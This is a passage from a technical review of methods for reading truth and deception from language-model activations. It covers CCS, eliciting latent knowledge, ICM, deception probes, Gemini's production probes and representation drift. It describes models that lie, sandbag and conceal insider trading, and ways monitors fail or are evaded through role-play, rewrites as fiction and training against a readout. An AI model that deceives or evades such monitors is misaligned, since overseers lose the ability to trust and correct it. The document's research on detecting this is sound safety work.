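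These results make it plausible that a monitor for one known concept could be moved to a larger model. The developer would still need labelled examples to test it there, but might need fewer than for building a new monitor. The results do not show that a list of features would remain complete. If an auditor has identified 10,000 features in a small model and all of them reappear in a larger model that has 50,000, the list covers only 20 per cent of the larger model's features. The rest could include features underlying the abilities that made the larger model worth auditing.

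A linear translation can't supply the missing features. If the smaller model's activations have 2,048 entries and the larger model's have 4,096, the translated steering vectors Av span at most 2,048 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,048 dimensions of the larger model that they can't reach. Features that carry over may also be too broad. If Cammarata is right that larger networks learn narrower concepts, a single direction for deception in the smaller model might correspond to many in the larger one.

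Researchers can look for new features directly with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of the smaller and larger models together. Some of its latents may be active only for the larger model, and an auditor can examine those first. But Tang and colleagues' proofs also cover crosscoders, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well without recovering the features of either.

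## Searching for a model's knowledge without labels

Uniqueness matters even to an auditor who only wants to read out what a model knows. This is most needed on questions that nobody can answer, where researchers have no labels to train or check a probe. Some methods therefore search for knowledge by its structure alone, using constraints such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge" as shorthand for the information about the world in a model's weights, which avoids the dispute over whether models have beliefs.

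### The vault and its camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor would presumably have had to work out that someone would tamper with the camera, so its internals should contain that information somewhere.

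An obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label scenes that they fully understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault. Two very different reporters would get all of these scenes right:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
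- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

The two reporters disagree only when the footage would fool people, and the developers have no reliable labels for those scenes. Both reporters have the same loss in training, so the data don't favour the direct translator. Labelling errors would even favour the human simulator, because it would copy them. If people mislabelled 1 per cent of the scenes, the human simulator would match every label, while the direct translator would match 99 per cent.

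More cameras would help until the system found a plan that fooled all of them. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) approached the same problem experimentally in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a linear probe without using labels or the model's own answers. It starts from contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both versions and record the activation at the last token.

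The two activations in a pair differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Normalisation is meant to remove the first difference. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 5 after "Yes" and 1 after "No", and the second entry is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If the right answer is yes, the "Yes" activation is (5, 1) and the "No" activation is (1, −1). If the right answer is no, they are (5, −1) and (1, 1). With equal numbers of each kind of question, the average "Yes" activation is (5, 0) and the average "No" activation is (1, 0). Subtracting these averages leaves (0, 1) for every true statement and (0, −1) for every false one, so the activations now differ only by whether the statement is true.

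The probe converts each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true. Let p⁺ be its output for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ its output for the "No" statement. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Some examples:

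- 0.9 and 0.1: 0 + 0.01 = 0.01
- 0.5 and 0.5: 0 + 0.25 = 0.25
- 0 and 0: 1 + 0 = 1

A probe could score perfectly without the confidence loss by returning 0.5 for everything, or without the consistency loss by calling every statement false. To answer a question after training, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and take a result above 0.5 as one answer and a result below 0.5 as the other.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten data sets covering sentiment, topics, common sense and other tasks. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets. The averages for the other five were:

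| Method | Labels for training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | No | 62.8 |
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that half fall on each side | No | 67.2 |
| CCS | No | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression on the activations | Yes | 83.7 |

CCS beat the adjusted answers by 4 points on average. The gain was 12.7 points for T5, a Google model, but averaged slightly less than 2 points for the other four models. For one of those four, CCS did worse than the model's answers.

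Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting incorrectly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model seems to have known some correct answers that it did not give. However, the researchers found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model without leading it to imitate the errors. They did not test any model that was actively lying.

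Swapping the two sides of the probe leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues used the test labels to pick the more accurate choice, so no probe could score below 50 per cent. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the true side without labels. If half of all statements are true, and statements are independent of one another, only a quarter of the combinations "A and B" are true. The true side is therefore the one that covers a smaller share of conjunctions than of single statements. But a side that meant "people believe this" would also cover a smaller share of conjunctions.

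### Why the loss does not single out truth

CCS relies on the assumption that few properties other than truth are consistent in this way. Suppose a film review is positive, but the prompt adds that someone called Alice thinks it is negative. One probe could detect truth and another could detect agreement with Alice:

| Statement | Truth probe | Alice probe |
|---|---|---|
| "It is positive" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
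| "It is negative" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both have a loss of 0.01, as does any probe that returns 0.9 and 0.1 for a property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair.

Farquhar and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is any assignment of 0 or 1 to the questions. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero for each question. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are exactly h. For 600 questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰, such assignments, and only one of them answers every question correctly.

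A second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. Replacing both of a probe's outputs for a question with 1 minus their value flips its answer. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss falls from 0.09 to 0.04, because it is lower when an output is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this bias and correct it by using the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. That number is 0.2 before and after the flip, so the corrected loss stays the same. Any probe can therefore be turned into one that gives any chosen set of answers, with no change in loss, by flipping its answers wherever they differ from the chosen ones.

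The theorems show that these probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Restricting the search to linear probes doesn't help much when the data set has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, because a linear probe can then fit almost any labels. In that case, the probe that training finds depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

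The earlier example shows why if we add a third entry to the activations, which is 3 when a statement agrees with Alice and −3 when it disagrees. If she says yes to half the questions, normalisation does not change this entry. A probe with a weight of 1 on the truth entry returns 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.07. With the same weight on the Alice entry, it returns 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.002. Larger weights would make either loss arbitrarily small, but training starts from small weights, and at first it can reduce the loss faster by using the larger entry.

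### Planted words and a character's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They first added "Banana" to the end of half of their film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. CCS had classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced its accuracy to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. Two other methods that use no labels, clustering and principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation), failed in the same way. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations.

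In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The researchers chose at random whether her opinion of each review was positive or negative, and included that opinion in the prompt. The probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model further trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar result. They also point out that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in her opinion, rather than represent Alice's beliefs.

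A third test avoided that shortcut. Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a passage after reading examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gives a wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. The final question did not include her answer, so a probe could predict it only from her general habit. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on companies while doing fairly well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answers, and on T5-FLAN-XXL all the methods stayed accurate. The failure is therefore not inevitable, but an auditor without labels would not know which probes to trust.

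The results can vary with the prompt even without a distractor. On questions about common misconceptions, the probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. Without labels, researchers would have no principled way to choose the better prompt.

### Sentences and their negations

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta, the probes reached very low losses but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. Most of them had learned to detect negation. At one layer, a probe returned 0.990 on average for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one, although only about half the sentences in each group were true.

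Normalisation would have prevented this for a perfectly linear probe on the training sentences, because no flat boundary can separate two groups with the same average. But the reported figures come from a small neural network, which can use other differences, such as how widely each group is spread. Levinstein and Herrmann obtained similar results with the other designs they tried, though the probes sometimes learned different properties unrelated to truth. Labels did not solve the problem of negation either. Probes trained on labelled affirmative sentences were over 80 per cent accurate on scientific facts but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on their negations.

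They accept that better normalisation might remove negation, but their main objection would remain. Let T be the claim that a sentence is true and B the claim that most people believe it. Then

P(T and B) + P(not T or not B) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can be as coherent as a probe for "true". Requiring a probe's outputs to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some of the properties it might track, but many would remain, including some that agree with truth on every question people can check.

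The probe's outputs also don't measure the model's confidence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards outputs near 0 or 1 however uncertain the model is.

### Defences and repairs

In 2023 Scott Emmons argued that most of CCS's success came from the contrast pairs rather than its loss. Burns and colleagues' own results support this. When they subtracted one normalised activation in each pair from the other and took the direction in which these differences varied most, they got 70.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.2 per cent for CCS. Subtraction removes what the two texts share, such as the topic and style of a review, and leaves what depends on the answer. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method and CCS also agreed on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

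Farquhar and colleagues accept that this makes contrast pairs useful for reducing irrelevant variation. But it also undermines the argument that CCS finds truth by its logical structure, since a method that ignores that structure does almost as well. Agreement with Alice also depends on the answer, so subtraction does not remove it.

Another repair aims to remove the distractors. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes the difference between answer words is the most prominent feature of the pairs and knowledge is the second. If a distractor comes second, one can sort the questions into clusters, such as "Banana" and "Shed", and normalise each separately. Within each cluster, the "positive" and "negative" statements would then have the same average, so a linear probe could no longer separate them by answer word, and a probe that relied on the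 last word would fail.

This approach suits distractors that divide the questions into a few groups. A person's mistaken beliefs about thousands of separate matters might not form such groups, so the approach might not remove the human simulator. The clustering could also remove the model's knowledge if it separated the questions whose answer is yes from the rest.

To judge any repair, researchers need models known to answer falsely despite having the right information. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and others trained models to give false answers when the context contains a particular marker. Because the researchers know both the true answer and the answer the model learned to give, they can see which one a readout follows. This is a fairer test than adding "Banana" to a prompt, but it still only covers questions that people can answer, and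 the model's errors follow a rule that people chose.

Burns suggested in 2022 that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them and work out which was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. They expect future methods to confuse a model's knowledge with that of characters it can simulate, even if the methods impose more consistency rules. Work on lie detectors, including probes trained with labels, fits this concern. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many of eight existing probes failed when models played characters with false beliefs.

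### Labels that predict one another

More recent work uses a model's answers instead of its activations. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), hides each label in turn, takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives it when shown all the others, and adds up the results. For 100 labels, the total is about −10.5 if each gets a probability of 0.9 and about −69.3 if each gets 0.5. A higher total is better.

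If every claim were labelled "true", the labels would also be easy to predict, so ICM subtracts a penalty from the score for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps every change that improves the score. It sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

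ICM matched training on the correct labels in tests on mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. It beat training on labels from individual human annotators at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, though success in that test meant agreeing with the majority vote of four people. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model from 2025. It scored about as well on average as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

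"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also describes a task on which ICM was expected to fail. ICM had to pick the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant containing the word "sun", and it did no better than guessing. It can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, and truth may not be the only one that fits. "Correct" and "what a careful reader would accept as correct" may both be prominent, and under either concept, each label may be easy to predict from the others. This ambiguity can arise even though ICM doesn't use a linear probe or read activations, so the same ambiguity in CCS is not just a fault of linear readouts.

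*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a model assigns to its own behaviour across contexts, and treats the pretrained model as a prior, or starting assumption, about which answers go together. Maximising coherence then means choosing the answers with the shortest description under that prior. The main theorem is that self-improvement succeeds when the prior closely approximates the process that generates the data. The search uses no labels, but the paper classes the full pipeline as semi-supervised. On this account, ICM should do well where the model learned the right pattern in pretraining, and there is less reason to trust it where the pretraining text lacks the relevant information or is wrong.

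### Questions that people cannot check

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing questions beyond human ability with a task in which the model read two blog posts and picked the one written by a man. Five annotators were 60 per cent accurate on the test questions. ICM reached 80 per cent, the same as training on the correct labels. If the model had only reproduced the annotators' answers, it should have scored about 60 per cent, so it was not acting as a human simulator on this task.

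This is evidence that structure can draw out knowledge that a model's supervisors lack. But Wen and colleagues could measure the 80 per cent only because the bloggers had stated their gender. The pretraining text probably also contained many posts by people who stated theirs, which would have given the model a good prior. A developer trying to find out whether an AI system has tampered with a camera in a way no person could detect would have no such record to check against, and text written by people would contain few examples of the right answer.

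None of these methods has been shown to identify knowledge that nobody can check, and testing them against known answers cannot fully show that they do. Such tests can still rule out bad readouts, and a method that passed them on many kinds of hidden knowledge would deserve more trust than one that passed on a few. Results on models with hidden beliefs are not yet good. Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that activation probes became much less accurate on models trained to hold beliefs that contradict what they say, and concluded that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

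An auditor could still use a readout to find questions where its result differs from the model's answer, then investigate those questions by other means. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a readout for knowledge that a model withholds and recommends using it alongside other checks in an audit. Its experiments include a model trained to evade the readout.

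## Labelled probes for truth and deception

Labels remove some of the ambiguity in searching for a model's knowledge. If researchers label statements they know to be true or false, a probe that follows Alice's opinions will score badly on the ones she gets wrong. But each labelled example has several properties. A probe trained on lies about geography may learn to detect falsehood, the instruction to lie or the style of the reply, which may not occur together in other settings.

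### Three possible targets

Developers who want to catch a deceptive model could train a probe to detect any of three things:

- **A false statement.** A model that misremembers a date makes one without lying.
- **A statement the model believes is false.** *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a lie as a false statement that a model makes despite demonstrably "knowing" the truth. This includes wrong answers that a user has asked for.
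- **An intent to mislead.** This does not require a false statement. Asked whether a program is safe, a model could list the ten tests it passed and omit the one it failed.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied only truth, not deception. When a model is asked for a wrong answer and replies "Paris is in Egypt", they class the reply as compliance, not deception.

Beliefs are harder to label than facts, and intents are harder still. Researchers can check a fact in an encyclopaedia, but to label a belief they must find out separately what the model knows, for example by asking the same question without any pressure to lie. To label an intent, they also need evidence of what the model was trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently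 label as deceptive or honest. A high score may therefore show only that a detector agrees with doubtful labels.

### Building a probe

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues use a recipe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others introduced in 2025. They give the model each of a small set of simple factual statements twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The statement is the same both times, so its wording cannot reveal the label.

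To train the probe, the researchers record the residual stream at one layer for every token of a statement except the last five. Leaving out those tokens removes the part that makes "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" true. They then fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction preceded the statement. To score a new response, they average the probe's scores over all its tokens except the last five. A monitor would raise an alarm if this average exceeded a threshold.

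Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and none of the other choices accounted for more than 3 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. However, the training label records only which instruction the model received, so a probe could instead learn to detect that the model was told to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests transfer between instructed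 deception and deception that a model starts by itself. It also reports that success in detecting deception and success in controlling it do not always go together.

### Truth and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark looked for truth directions in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. To find where a model stores whether a statement is true, they first patched activations between pairs of statements such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Some of the influential activations were at the end of the statement, including its final punctuation, so they trained probes there. Their simplest probe direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

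In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes' directions also affected the models' answers. In the 13-billion model, adding a direction learned from statements about cities moved the verdict on false translations 85 per cent of the way to the verdict on true ones. Subtracting it from true translations moved the verdict 97 per cent of the way to the verdict on false ones. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, had 70 per cent of the full effect when added and 54 per cent when subtracted, so not all of this influence is specific to truth.

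Negation caused trouble. In some middle layers, statements about cities separated into true and false along one direction, and their negations separated along a nearly perpendicular one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also represents how closely two things are associated. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for true and −1 for false, and the second is 2 for closely associated places and −2 for others:

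- "Paris is in France": (1, 2)
- "Paris is in Japan": (−1, −2)
- "Paris is not in France": (−1, 2)
- "Paris is not in Japan": (1, −2)

A probe trained only on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" learns the direction (2, 4). A positive score means the probe classifies a statement as true. It gives 6 for "Paris is not in France" and −6 for "Paris is not in Japan", so it gets both negations wrong. Training on all four statements gives the direction (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly. Marks and Tegmark found that including negated statements in training improved transfer to other negated statements.

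Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, proposed a remedy that uses two directions in a model's activations. As Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) describe it in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, one direction represents truth and the other represents polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Projecting activations onto the plane these directions define helps a probe avoid mistaking negation for lying. But when Moustafa and colleagues tested the method on deception, it performed about as well as ordinary logistic regression and failed on the same kinds of lie.

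### From simple facts to strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and his co-authors tested whether a probe trained on simple facts, such as statements about whales, could detect deception that served a goal. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the tests included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on both, so it apparently worked in situations very different from its training data.

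The probe also gave high scores to some completely honest responses. Avi Parrack and others later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect departures from plain factual talk.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the default instructions to Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten data sets. The AUROC was 0.984 when the model tried to convince someone of a falsehood on request, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark, where the model knows a fact but has an incentive to lie about it. Gemma generated its own responses for these tests, so the difference in model may explain part of the gap on sandbagging.

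One MASK example shows that a deception probe can respond to something other than lying. The prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who may downplay facts to protect the company, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before two crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to a departure from the role.

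They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and dishonesty under pressure. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each data set raised the average score to 0.797. But they used the test labels to choose, so this figure is an upper bound, and the MASK score was still only 0.697. On artificial data sets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases. Probes trained directly on examples from each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two classes, though some of it may have been specific to each data set.

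### Lies that reverse the reading

Moustafa and colleagues used four parts of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and others, to test an open model from Mistral. They trained logistic probes on examples that included direct fabrications, then applied the probes to other lies. The table shows results from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The last column gives the score of a probe that was trained on part of the same data set and used the activations at a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

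| The lie | AUROC of the transferred probe | Lies caught (%) | AUROC with labels from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 99 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Contradicting its earlier answer to a biosecurity or cybersecurity question | 0.31 | 76 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0 | 0.95 |

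In the third row, the probe caught most of the lies only because it flagged so many answers, and it tended to score honest answers higher than lies. In the last row, the ranking was almost completely reversed. Flipping the output would raise the last row's AUROC to 0.87 but lower the first row's to 0.16, and a developer facing a new kind of lie would not know whether a high score indicated lying or honesty.

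Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe might instead have responded to style, because a false denial can resemble a polite refusal. They acknowledge that differences between the training and test data probably contributed to the result.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) explain such failures while keeping the idea of a general truth direction. They tested probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, on two other sets. One of these sets contained sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

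In the other set, the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because telling the truth broke that instruction. A probe that tracked only factual truth should score close to 0 on this set, so a score near 0.55 suggests that the instruction also disturbed the probe's reading of factual truth.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as a probe trained for that dataset. A shared direction therefore exists, but training on narrower sets had not isolated it. This result helps a developer who has examples of every kind of lie, but it does not show that the shared direction would detect a new kind.

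Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the target set. If w and v are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, their measure is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer. Some of that fit is unsurprising, since probes with highly correlated scores will classify similarly. The prediction also requires labels from the target set, which a developer looking for an unknown form of deception does not have.

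### When a conversation changes the reading

In all these tests, the probe fails on new material. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a probe's reading for the same question and answer can reverse during a conversation, even though the model's weights stay the same.

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They asked it yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression on general questions to find a factuality direction. Because this direction might only track which answer the model considered appropriate, they added examples from an "opposite day" prompt, which told the model to give wrong answers. They kept the factual labels for these examples, so the probe had to distinguish the correct answer from the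 one the prompt called for.

For a question q with right answer a⁺ and wrong answer a⁻, let φ be the probe's score. Their measure is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

summed over the questions. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −3, the question adds 5. If these later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means that, overall, the probe reads the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

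Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations that other models or writers had produced. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's margin stayed roughly constant for general questions, but for questions related to the conversation, it went from positive to negative in both cases. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent on the consciousness questions and from 77.8 per cent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts. A developer who checked the probe mid-conversation with general questions would have seen little sign of the problem.

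The reversal also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, possibly because the smallest model followed the conversation less well.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Two science-fiction stories, clearly presented as fiction, changed the reading much less, even though one was about a language model that becomes conscious. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the reading moved part of the way back. These quick reversals fit role-play better than a lasting change of belief.

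They have not identified the mechanism, and they tested few conversations. Asking the question may shift the role the model plays. They took the readings after the answer, so they could not easily test whether the representations they read caused the answer. In a separate experiment, they steered the model before it answered. A vector that pushed it towards "yes" with no prior conversation pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, but the effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation.

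Under either explanation, a fixed threshold on this direction would not be a reliable lie detector. A model that adopted a role in which false claims were normal could mislead someone without triggering the detector. Steering towards "this is real use" could also have the wrong effect late in a long test.

### One deceptive response in 10,000

Even a probe that generalised well would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. A million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag 95 of these and 9,999 honest ones, so the share of correct alarms would be

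95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 per cent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Estimating a rate that low takes a very large test set, since even 100,000 honest responses would produce only nine or ten false alarms.

A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier examines every flagged response, confirms 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the honest ones. About 86 deceptive and 100 honest responses remain, so 46 per cent of the final alarms are correct. The slower classifier runs on only about 1 per cent of the traffic. However, the two stages together catch about 86 per cent of the deception instead of 95, and the second stage cannot recover anything that the probe missed.

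This assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If both the probe and the second classifier flag fiction, the classifier might confirm half of the probe's false alarms, and only 1.7 per cent of the final alarms would be correct. A classifier that reads only the text may also dismiss a true alarm when the text looks innocent, which is when a probe would be most useful.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a defence against jailbreaks, gives some evidence on whether probes and classifiers make independent errors. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 selects which exchanges go to a second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of a small separate classifier. The errors of the probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

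### Probes in production

Google has deployed probes in publicly available versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. These requests are easier to label than deception by the model, because security experts can judge a request by reading it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes.

The threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a legitimate security question counted less than one. The weights reflect the base rate, since almost all traffic is harmless.

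Prompt length was a major difficulty. Averaging a probe's score over a prompt of 900,000 tokens can hide a short malicious request. If 100 tokens score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.999. Taking the highest score finds the request, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off a false alarm. The selected design averages scores within windows of ten tokens, weighting some tokens more than others, and takes the highest window average. The table gives error rates in per cent.

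| Method | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 1.01 | 13.6 |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

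The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. But at the false-alarm rate in the table, it would flag 7,000 of every million ordinary short prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a two-stage system that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

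The probes remained seriously vulnerable to deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them and Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

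## How representations change during training

Even without an attacker, a monitor such as Google's can fail when the developer updates the model it reads. A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one network. After further training, those activations may encode the concept differently, but the probe's weights stay the same. Representation drift is a change in how a model encodes a concept that makes an old readout less accurate. This can happen without changing the model's behaviour. A model could refuse exactly the same requests as before while encoding harmfulness along a new direction, and a developer who tested only its answers would have no reason to suspect that the monitor had become less accurate.

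### Measuring drift

Researchers can measure how much a representation has changed in several ways, which can disagree. They can apply an old probe to the new model and record its accuracy, or fit a new probe and measure the angle between the old and new probes' directions. They can also pass the new model's activations through an old sparse autoencoder and measure how much worse it reconstructs them than the old ones.

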